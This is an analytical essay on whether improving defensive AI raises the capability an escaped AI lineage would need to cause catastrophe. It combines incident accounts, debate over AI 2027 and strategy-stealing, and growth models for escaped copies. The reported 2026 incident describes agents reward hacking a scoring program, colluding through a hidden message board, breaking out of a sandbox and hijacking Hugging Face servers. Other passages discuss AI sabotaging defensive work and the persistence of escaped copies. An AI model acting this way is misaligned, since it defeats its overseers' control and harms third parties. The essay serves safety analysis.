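# How defensive AI changes the capability an escaped AI needs to cause a catastrophe

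## What counts as an escape, and when it becomes catastrophic

An AI system escapes when it starts running on computers that its developer does not control and cannot shut down. AI safety researchers treat escape as a distinct danger because the developer can no longer switch the system off as a last resort when other safeguards fail. A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. A system that obtained its own weights could therefore copy itself, and with time and money it might train better successors. The escaped system, its copies and the successors it builds form an escaped lineage.

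The defending side consists of the people, institutions and aligned AI systems that find, contain and oppose a lineage. An aligned system is one that reliably does what its legitimate overseers intend, including when the job is to work against other AI systems. How capable a lineage would need to be to do lasting damage depends on how good this defence is, and the defence increasingly relies on AI. Progress in AI can therefore strengthen both sides, and it is not obvious which gains more.

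### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping and infiltrating

Newspapers in 2026 used "escape" for several different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He writes that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, but that full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

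Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, either through a technical flaw or by fooling a person. Sourbut estimates that cybercrime does trillions of dollars of damage worldwide each year, but thinks the problem is largely manageable because defenders find many holes at least as soon as attackers do, and patch them. AI systems have tried deception as well as technical attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two leading models had tried to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project during testing, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

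Breaking out means getting past the restrictions of a sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer tests a model. A model can do this without breaking into other systems. In August 2026, the security firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a sandbox and then attacked no one, according to Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet*. Models from Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, broke into outside companies' systems during security tests without having to defeat a sandbox, because the contractor running the tests had mistakenly left the internet connection open.

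In a full escape, the model runs where its developer cannot reach it. In an infiltration, it stays on the developer's machines but works outside the developer's oversight. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, makes a similar distinction in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. The essay calls a rogue deployment external if it runs on computers the developer does not control, and internal if it runs on the developer's own. Infiltration could lead to escape if the model used its access to copy the weights out.

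### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of breaking out and breaking in together happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, on tens of thousands of agents. An agent is a running instance of a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Some agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, and others ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the limits of what the models could do.

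Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could install software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and see traces of one another's activity there. Two outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the trouble to tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed one another in Artifactory. On the evening of July 8, one of them set up a message board by writing messages in folder names. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

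METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had solved their tasks. But they wrongly believed that the program would read their transcripts to check how they had got the codes.

OpenAI described the route in a technical report that August. On July 9 an agent got past the company's network controls through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet. The next day an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On July 11 agents uploaded doctored datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose their own credentials and then run the agents' commands. The agents went from a foothold on one server to administrative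 access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the announcement a day later, when credentials it had found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face knew were stolen. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down nearly everything running on the research model and closely related models and locked away their weights. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, except for one overlooked version that kept running until July 29.

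This was a breakout followed by a break-in, but not a full escape, because the model kept running on OpenAI's computers, inside OpenAI's tests. Only a short script ran on Hugging Face's servers, where it fetched new commands from the model every five seconds and sent back the results. The attack wound down when many of the test runs ended on July 12, whereas an escaped lineage would have carried on. The classification is an inference from where the agents ran and how they stopped, but the evidence for it is good. Even so, for a week after the attack OpenAI could have stopped the model responsible but did not know there was anything to stop. A model that had set out to copy its weights would have had that week to do it.

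A later episode came closer to infiltration. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to forge administrator credentials. Agents also gained full control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud. METR did not examine these events, which fell outside the period it had agreed to study.

Experts disagree about whether this was a loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. According to the same article, a United Nations scientific panel had defined loss of control that September as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two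 researchers known for their scepticism about runaway AI, disagree with Russell. They concede that companies' basic controls were worse than they had expected. But in The Indian Express's summary, they argue that the agents were still pursuing their assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that there is little sign so far that agents have lasting goals of their own. Each side is partly right under the panel's definition. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents. It closed one route through Artifactory on July 5 and 6 and restarted the tests on July 7, but the agents found another route within two days. OpenAI could still stop them, however, and that part of the definition determines whether an escape has taken place.

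### Persisting, growing and causing a catastrophe

After escaping, a lineage has to persist, which means keeping at least one copy running while defenders look for it. Many possible escapes would fail quickly. For example, a copy that rents a cloud server with a stolen credit card would run only until the bank cancels the card.

Traces an AI leaves behind do not count as persistence, because they do nothing until a model that can use them is running. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had started a separate message board in May on an obscure German wiki, with roughly 18,000 messages on it. The board outlasted the agents that wrote on it, just as the signing keys in Artifactory outlasted the agents that stole them. Such traces can still give a later system a head start, as the keys did.

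Suppose two copies run on neglected university servers, drawing too little power for anyone to notice, and the lineage replaces each copy it loses. The lineage persists but does not grow. To grow, it must gain running copies faster than it loses them. The growth threshold is the point at which gains equal losses, and this balance can be written in the same form as an epidemic's reproduction number.

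A growing lineage may still fall short of catastrophe. It might spread over thousands of rented machines, pay for them by fraud and cost businesses billions of dollars, while hospitals, power grids and governments kept working and defenders slowly contained it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under hidden control. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. No test result supports the date he gave. The lineage itself might not grow in such a takeover, since a hijacked machine can carry out commands without being able to run the model that sends them, as Hugging Face's 41 servers did. A loss of that size is also smaller than Sourbut's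 figure for what cybercrime already costs in a year. Societies could recover from it, unless the failure of the internet also cut off food or power supplies.

A catastrophe is irreversible harm to society as a whole, such as the death of a large part of the population or a permanent loss of human control over the institutions that run a country. The catastrophic threshold is the minimum capability and resources a lineage would need to cause a catastrophe against the defence it faces.

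A lineage might not need to grow, although growth is the obvious way to gather resources. Two or three copies on a single hidden server could guide a small group of people through making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. They would only have to persist until the work was done, and a defender watching for spreading copies would see nothing unusual. No such case is known, but a much milder one shows that a few agents can do harm. In *Rogue AI*, Furze relays a Financial Times report that at most eight agents compromised 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records belonging to a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Those agents were not an escaped lineage, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

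### A threshold that moves with the defence

The catastrophic threshold depends on both the attacker and the defence. If *D* is the state of the defence at a given moment, the threshold is a function *T*(*D*), and a lineage can cause a catastrophe when its capability and resources exceed *T*(*D*). Treating capability as a single quantity is a simplification, because a lineage may be poor at hacking but good at biology. It can also choose its method of attack, so a society with excellent computer security but no way to stop an epidemic has a low threshold.

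The incidents of 2026 show the same dependence on a small scale. In June, agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory through a particular flaw. After OpenAI blocked that path in early July, agents had to find a new flaw to get through. This raised the ability required, but not by enough to keep them out. At Hugging Face, different models faced much the same defence. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on one server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further, whereas agents running the research model got from similar footholds to administrative access. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so size does not explain the gap, but the research model's training in persistence and collaboration may. Where the defence was poor, agents needed little skill. Anthropic said that its models had got into real companies with basic techniques such as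 guessing weak passwords, and two of the three companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Defence in this sense includes much more than computer security. Food reserves, spare transformers for the power grid and the capacity to make medicines quickly all raise the threshold, because they let a society repair some harms that would otherwise be irreversible. AI can also contribute to defence. After the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to search its critical systems for vulnerabilities.

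The capability levels in AI developers' safety frameworks serve a different purpose. A safety framework is a published policy in which a company states the precautions it will take once its models reach certain levels of ability, for instance in hacking or biology. A model might reach one such level when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help. To decide which safeguards a release needs, OpenAI also runs ExploitGym on the model beforehand, with the filters that would block dangerous requests turned off so that the results reflect the model's underlying ability.

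Such a level describes the model, so if the test stays the same, a model that reaches the level one year still reaches it the next, even if the world's software, its power grids or the AI systems guarding them have changed. Those changes can raise or lower the catastrophic threshold. A model could therefore reach a high level and be too weak to overcome the defences of its day, while another could fall below the level and still be dangerous because the defences had a weakness it could exploit. Levels are not entirely independent of defences, since a phrase like "well-protected software" assumes a standard that changes as protection improves. Developers still have a practical reason to prefer levels, because a company can test its own model before release but cannot test the whole world's defences.

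## The argument that later escapes matter less

In July 2026 OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. If someone stole those weights in 2030 and the model escaped, it would be no more capable than in 2026, but it would face four more years of defensive work, much of it done by better AI systems. If the capability needed to cause a catastrophe had risen in that time, the model would fall further short of it.

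The same reasoning seems to extend to escapes in general. It has four premises:

1. When aligned AI systems become more capable, defences improve as well, and the catastrophic threshold rises.
2. An escaped lineage starts out weaker than the defending side.
3. The lineage cannot grow faster than the defending side.
4. The defending side keeps advancing, and its AI systems stay aligned.

The conclusion is that per-escape risk, the probability that one given escape ends in catastrophe, falls over time.

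The argument needs all four. Better aligned systems would not help if nobody used them to protect hospitals and power grids. A lineage that started out stronger than its opponents could win at once, and one that grew faster than they did could hide until it was strong enough to win. Even a slow-growing lineage could catch up if the defenders stopped improving, or find allies if the defenders' own AI systems were misaligned.

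However, a lineage can be weaker than the defending side and still be above the catastrophic threshold. For example, a few hidden copies could guide people through making a pathogen. The argument therefore holds only if a lineage that starts out weaker also starts below the threshold.

With that addition, the premises imply that a lineage never reaches the threshold, because it starts below it and never grows faster than the threshold rises. Per-escape risk would then be zero in both 2026 and 2030, so it could not fall. The argument makes more sense as a claim about odds. Nobody knows exactly how capable a lineage is or how good the defences are, and either estimate could be badly wrong. The further below the threshold a lineage starts, the less likely it is to cross it. Whether later escapes matter less therefore depends largely on whether later lineages start further below the threshold.

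### The same model later, or the newest model later

The margin, *M* = *T* − *C*, is the catastrophic threshold on the day of the escape (*T*) minus the lineage's starting capability (*C*). If the margin is negative, the lineage could cause a catastrophe as soon as it escaped.

The table compares what happens when a 2026 model escapes in 2026, when the same model escapes in 2030, and when the best model of 2030 escapes. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows differ only in how fast AI has progressed.

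| Escape | Threshold | Starting capability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 model, in 2026 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Same 2026 model, in 2030 | 160 | 70 | 90 |
| Best 2030 model, after slow progress | 160 | 110 | 50 |
| Best 2030 model, after fast progress | 160 | 150 | 10 |

The fixed-model claim is that the same model is less dangerous if it escapes later. Here *C* is the same in both years, so the margin grows by exactly as much as the threshold rises, from 30 to 90. The claim holds whenever the threshold rises, however capable the model is.

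The newest-model claim is that an escape of the best model of its day becomes less dangerous over time. This is true only if the threshold rises faster than the best model's capability. In the table, the threshold rises by 60 points. With equally good defences, the margin widens to 50 points if the best model improves by 40, but shrinks to 10 if it improves by 80.

The newest-model claim matters more in practice, because a developer's newest model is usually the one whose escape people worry about. It is also much harder to establish, because a defence that can hold off the models already on sale may fail against the next one. Hugging Face's defence, for example, held back GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model.

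Even the fixed-model claim only compares two new escapes, so it doesn't apply to a lineage that escaped in 2026 and is still running in 2030, since that lineage has had four years to grow. The claim also requires a net rise in the threshold. If cheap laboratory equipment makes pathogens easier to produce, the threshold for a biological attack can fall even while computer security improves. And an old model that escapes in 2030 might download a newer model that a company has published and use it as a tool.

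How much a lineage can do depends on more than the capability of a single copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a population of collaborating agents above a critical size can grow without limit even though no individual agent improves. The starting capability *C* must therefore include the number of copies and the computing power they run on.

Using a single margin can also obscure a weak spot. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, proposes that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. It calls this the single domain theorem. The theorem is close to true by definition, but it implies that the overall margin is the smallest of the margins in computer security, biology, persuasion and so on. Suppose that between 2026 and 2030 the newest model's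 margin in computer security grows from 30 to 90, while its margin in biology falls from 40 to 20. The overall margin falls from 30 to 20, although the average has risen.

Whether offence or defence is pulling ahead also depends on the scale used to measure capability, which should match how a lineage would grow. Suppose that capability means the length of task a system can complete, that the threshold rises from 10 hours to 100, and that the best model improves from 5 hours to 60. The gap has widened from 5 hours to 40, but the earlier model needed one doubling to reach the threshold, and the later one needs only about three quarters of a doubling. If lineages improve by doubling at a steady rate, the later model is closer to causing a catastrophe.

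### Strategy-stealing

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an earlier, precise version of the idea that a small hostile AI should stay small in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether humans could expect to decide what happens to 99% of the universe's resources. He takes an argument that they could from Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the field. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so the AI ends up with 1%.

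The symmetry holds only if each group can do whatever the AI can do. This is the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. Strategies for gathering resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits to humans. Other strategies work better for the larger side. For example, if the AI prefers to cooperate with those who share its values, humans can do the same, and they have more potential partners.

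Christiano assumes that a side's final share depends on its starting share, though he was not writing about the date of an escape. If he is right, a lineage that starts on two servers will end up with a smaller share when the defenders have more computing power. That supports the fixed-model claim. It also supports the premise that a lineage cannot outgrow the defenders, since they could use any method of growth that the lineage could.

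The assumption is much less useful against destruction, because it concerns how much influence each side ends up with, and a lineage could cause a catastrophe without gaining any. If the lineage releases a plague, the defenders gain nothing by releasing another. Christiano acknowledges this kind of problem by including human fragility among eleven ways the assumption could fail. People need air, food and ecosystems that an AI may not need, so an AI can gain an advantage by threatening them. He also imagines the side with 1% threatening to destroy the world unless it receives half, a threat the majority cannot copy because it has too much to lose.

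The two sides may also devote different shares of their resources to the conflict. Christiano estimates that an AI with 1% of all resources might end up with about 10% of the influence over the future, instead of 1%, if it devotes everything to gaining influence and humans devote only a tenth. The AI then uses 1 unit against the humans' 9.9. An escaped lineage could likewise put all its computing power into growth, while most of the defenders' chips handled customers' requests. The defenders' total resources would then overstate the strength of their defence.

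Aligned AIs also have to obey the law. A lineage can run on hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, whereas an aligned AI acts for people and companies that courts can hold responsible. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* treats this as a possibly decisive disadvantage, but also lists advantages that defenders get in return, including legal access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A lineage that must hide loses these advantages, which could easily outweigh the freedom to steal.

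Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from. He adds that a large majority doesn't need to copy a minority if it can stop the minority instead. This second argument is probably the better one for escapes, because defenders can switch off the lineage's servers, provided they can find them.

Christiano considers the most important failure to be that people may learn to build capable AI without learning to align it. An unaligned AI could then build powerful successors, and humans could not copy the strategy because their own AI systems would not work for them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, objected in the comments that strategy-stealing looked more like a goal than an assumption. Christiano replied that he meant it as an assumption to use in arguments, for example to show that a proposed alignment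 method would be good enough. On either reading, the premise that the defenders' AI systems stay aligned needs separate evidence.

### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030, it quietly spreads biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

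In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. His argument implies that the threshold of capability an escaped AI needs to cause a catastrophe rises over time.

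His most concrete example is disease. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He thinks this would stop even measles from spreading. The individual figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them is only valid if the measures work independently and nearly everyone has them. Still, the example shows how several ordinary improvements could together greatly raise the threshold for a biological attack.

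Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage in computer security in the long run. An attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would find many bugs, but if such tools are widely available, developers can use them to fix bugs before releasing software. AI 2027 has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin also argues that if these copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario describes. He proposes that people counter superhuman persuasion with their own AI, only slightly less capable than the persuader, which would analyse what the persuader tells them.

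Buterin says these defences depend on several conditions. The human or AI authorities that run local physical security must not all be puppets of the hostile AI. The hostile AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin grants that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He describes his arguments as speculative and thinks they become stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive. He would rather make targets harder to attack than hunt down hostile systems.

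An escaped lineage is in some ways an easier opponent than Consensus-1, which has the trust of its developer and the government and controls vast factories. A lineage on stolen servers starts with none of these advantages, so the defences Buterin describes would have more time to work. But his claim that defences need not be perfect applies poorly to such a lineage. He argues that a high chance of an attack partly failing would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, and a small lineage with defenders closing in has no such position to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes a related remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, that a model about to be replaced might have to act as soon as it had any chance of winning.

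### The first replies

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day and answered it point by point. On defence, he argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that the most powerful AI systems at any given time must be aligned, though it may be tolerable if weaker ones are misaligned.

A 2026 model that escapes in 2030 would be one of the weaker systems by then, and on Kokotajlo's view the world could perhaps live with it. But if the best model of 2030 escaped and was misaligned, defenders would need an aligned system of about the same strength, and later progress would not guarantee one. Kokotajlo can therefore accept something close to the fixed-model claim and still reject the newest-model claim.

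He also says the scenario left out the defenders deliberately. As he imagines it, the leading companies buy, absorb or crush their competitors, and nobody learns to make AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI is misaligned too, so it has no reason to install Buterin's air filters. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, similarly argued in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that the defensive technology would come from the same AI systems that were planning the takeover, and that they could do the work badly or not at all.

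Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeover and the pace of AI progress, was more optimistic. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of an excellent project that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that employees could tell sabotage from an ordinary difference in priorities, or persuade their colleagues that they had found it. Davidson himself thought a company was unlikely to make the effort. The test would also miss any omitted project that the experts couldn't think of themselves, so it would become less useful as AI systems surpass the experts.

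Several strong AI systems would not necessarily help either. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that if all of them were misaligned, they might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could betray the others for a reward from humans. Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about whether aligned systems six months behind could mount a defence. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, later described a closer race in which the leading company has two rivals only one month behind.

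Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, raised a more basic doubt in the comments, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He repeated a question he had put to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead if progress is gradual. Some people develop delusions in long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI is that can talk them out of it, and why nobody built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences before the next disaster.

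Yudkowsky disputes the premise that gains in aligned AI become gains in defence. A society may be able to build a defence but not do so until after the harm. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it used its own models to search its critical systems for vulnerabilities after the July incident. But two examples do not show that defences never arrive in time, and in ordinary computer security defenders find and fix many flaws before anyone exploits them. It seems fairer to say that defences are generally delayed than that they fail completely.

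The fixed-model claim can survive a delay, because the threshold still rises, only later. The newest-model claim suffers more. Let *F*(*t*) be the capability of the frontier at time *t*. Suppose that defenders take *L* years to turn an AI system into working defences, and that these put the threshold *k* points above the capability of that system. The threshold is then *F*(*t* − *L*) + *k*, and the margin for the newest model is

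*M*(*t*) = *k* − [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − *L*)].

The term in brackets is AI's progress during the delay. If *k* is 30, the delay is two years and the frontier advances by 10 points a year, the margin is 10. If the frontier speeds up to 20 points a year, the margin falls to −10. Steady progress keeps the margin constant, so under these assumptions the newest-model claim fails even without an acceleration. For the margin to widen, progress must slow down, the delay must shorten or defenders must get more protection from each advance.

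Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a gloomier view before either essay on AI 2027. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-behaved AI would fail to stop out-of-control AI in many scenarios. One reason is that attack may be easier than defence. Another is that people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act. This distrust is a problem for the argument that later escapes matter less, because it can persist however capable the aligned systems become. If people refuse to give an aligned system access to the networks it is supposed to protect, making it more intelligent does little to help it defend them.

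### What does not follow

Even if the argument is correct, it is no reason to expect fewer escapes. Escapes could become common as more companies run more copies of more capable models. If each escape were half as likely to cause a catastrophe but there were three times as many escapes, the expected number of catastrophes would rise by half.

A lineage far below the catastrophic threshold might also do more damage than its predecessors because there would be more money online to steal. The argument does not cover infiltration. An infiltrating model might start with access to the developer's best chips and to the systems meant to catch it, so it would not necessarily start out weaker.

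The argument also doesn't show that developers should race ahead so that defences improve sooner. Faster AI progress helps defenders only if their AI systems are aligned and people use them, and it also makes the next AI that escapes more capable. Buterin still favours slowing the arrival of superintelligence, because this would give society time to build more of its defences before it needs them.

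## When an escaped population grows or dies out

An escaped lineage has to gain running copies at least as fast as it loses them, or it will eventually die out. Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka model this balance in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They measure a lineage's size in units, which are active AI systems that can help add more units. A hijacked machine that only carries out commands does not count as a unit.

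### Units that work alone

Suppose that each unit tries to add others by itself. An attempt takes an average time τ and succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ units on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. A population of *N* units can therefore expect to gain κ*qN* units and lose μ*N*, which gives

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ).

The population grows exponentially if *q* is greater than μ/κ and shrinks exponentially if *q* is smaller. The population's size doesn't affect this, because doubling the number of units doubles both gains and losses.

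For example, let μ be 0.10 and κ be 0.50, so that a tenth of the units disappear in each interval and half of the successful attempts leave one new working unit. The population then grows only if the success rate is above 0.20. At a success rate of 0.10 it shrinks by about 5% per interval, and at 0.30 it grows by about 5%.

The same condition can be stated as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. A unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κ*q* units in each, so over its lifetime it adds κ*q*/μ. The population grows if this number is above 1. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) derives a similar number for unsafe behaviour that spreads from one AI session to another. It also states that limited capacity and containment rules can shift the threshold, so people have to estimate the number for each deployment.

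Defenders can affect every quantity in the condition. Fixing flaws lowers *q* for a given model, finding and shutting down units raises μ, and leaving less spare computing power within reach lowers κ. Raising μ from 0.10 to 0.125 has the same effect as cutting κ from 0.50 to 0.40, since either change raises the required success rate from 0.20 to 0.25. Slowing each attempt also raises μ, because μ measures losses per attempt. If defenders remove 2% of units a day, making each attempt take ten days instead of five raises μ from about 10% to about 18%.

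No population grows once μ reaches κ, because even if every attempt succeeded, the gains would at most replace the losses. Defenders could therefore contain a lineage that is better at breaking into computers than they are at securing them, provided they found its copies quickly enough. This gives some support to the argument that later escapes matter less, although a more capable lineage would probably also be better at hiding, which would lower μ.

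The equation describes averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when its average growth is positive. If units appear and disappear one at a time, a lineage that starts from one unit with a reproduction number of 1.5 has a two-in-three chance of dying out. If it starts from ten independent units, the chance is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. A defence slightly too weak to prevent growth on average would still stop most escapes that start with one copy, but very few that start with ten.

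### How collaboration creates a critical population

In 1932 the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better because there are more of them. With a strong Allee effect, a population below some critical size shrinks, while a larger one grows.

Crawley and Tanaka argue that collaborating AI systems could behave in the same way. In the second version of their model, all *N* units make one joint attempt per interval. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*) and, if it does, adds κ*N* units. The population grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. Since *p* now rises with *N*, a large population can grow when a small population of identical units would shrink.

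To find out how quickly *p* rises, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that searching one level deeper always resolves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, but multiplies the work by a constant factor. If the useful work is proportional to the number of units, then

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(*N*/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate of a previously tested population, N_ref is the size of that population, and β is the collaboration gain. Doubling the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β). At the example value of β = 0.035, each doubling cuts that probability by only 2.4%.

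At the critical population, N_crit, the success rate equals μ/κ. The probability of failure is then 1 − μ/κ, so

(1 − p_ref)(N_crit/N_ref)^(−β) = 1 − μ/κ.

Solving for N_crit gives

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a success rate of 0.10, while μ/κ is 0.20. To grow, the population must reduce its probability of failure from 0.90 to 0.80, a ratio of 1.125. Raising 1.125 to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population of about 463. A population of 500 units could therefore grow even though the 16 units in the laboratory's test would fail to sustain themselves.

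But they would grow slowly. With μ at 0.10 and κ at 0.50, the equation implies that a population of 500 would need about 165 intervals to reach 1,000. If each attempt took a day, that would be more than five months. Crawley and Tanaka point out that growth per unit eventually approaches (κ − μ)/τ, which here would be 40% per interval. But the collaboration gain is so small that the population would have to reach roughly 3 × 10^28 units before joint attempts succeeded 90% of the time. "Takeoff", their word for growth beyond the critical size, could therefore be slow enough for defenders to respond.

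### When both sides improve

The formula also shows what happens when the defence and the attacker improve together. The first row of the table is the published example. The other two rows are additional calculations, not Crawley and Tanaka's, and keep N_ref at 16 and β at 0.035.

| Case | p_ref | μ/κ | Critical population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.20 | about 463 |
| Better defence | 0.10 | 0.25 | about 2,930 |
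| Better defence and a better attacker | 0.15 | 0.25 | about 570 |

A modest improvement in defence makes the critical population more than six times as large, but nearly all of that increase disappears if the attacker also improves modestly. If p_ref rose to about 0.156, the critical population would return to 463.

The distinction between the fixed-model and newest-model claims also applies to growth. If an old model escapes later, there is no reason to expect its success rate to rise, so any increase in μ/κ raises the critical population. For a new model, the change in critical population depends on the ratio of 1 − p_ref to 1 − μ/κ. In the table, the defenders cut 1 − μ/κ from 0.80 to 0.75, or by 6.3%, while the better attacker cuts its probability of failure from 0.90 to 0.85, or by 5.6%. The defenders' cut is slightly larger, so the newest model needs slightly more units to grow than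 its predecessor. It would need fewer if the attacker's cut were the larger one.

The timing of improvements in defence also matters. If μ/κ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, a growing population of 1,000 will start to shrink, but a population of 3,000 will keep growing because it is already above the new threshold.

The individual numbers are not very reliable. Because the exponent 1/β is almost 29, a 1% change in the ratio of failure probabilities changes the critical population by about a third. If the laboratory's estimate of p_ref were off by 0.02 in either direction, the critical population in the original example could be anywhere from about 240 to 870.

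### How much collaboration helps

The collaboration gain, β, is also uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from results that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On the software security test SEC-Bench Pro, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the model did. Across that range, the critical population in the original example would go from about 1,780 down to about 90. On a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.113 and 0.328. Each estimate rests on three data points, and Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a check that the results do not contradict their model.

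*Agensh* (Zhan, Song, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran larger experiments on ordinary programming, giving groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to work on five difficult tasks. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.31% with one agent to 28.78% with 128, which implies a β of about 0.026. On one task, the share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024, which implies a β of about 0.056. These values are close to those from SEC-Bench Pro, but writing software in a shared workspace is very different from spreading while defenders shut copies down.

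The benefit of collaboration might also run out. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding agents helps mainly with speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. In one variant of the population model, the useful work levels off as the population approaches a few thousand units. The critical population is then about 550 instead of 463, but it exists only if β is above 0.0259. Below that value, every population shrinks. Some of the measured values are near this minimum, so whether a critical population exists could depend on whether Naam is right.

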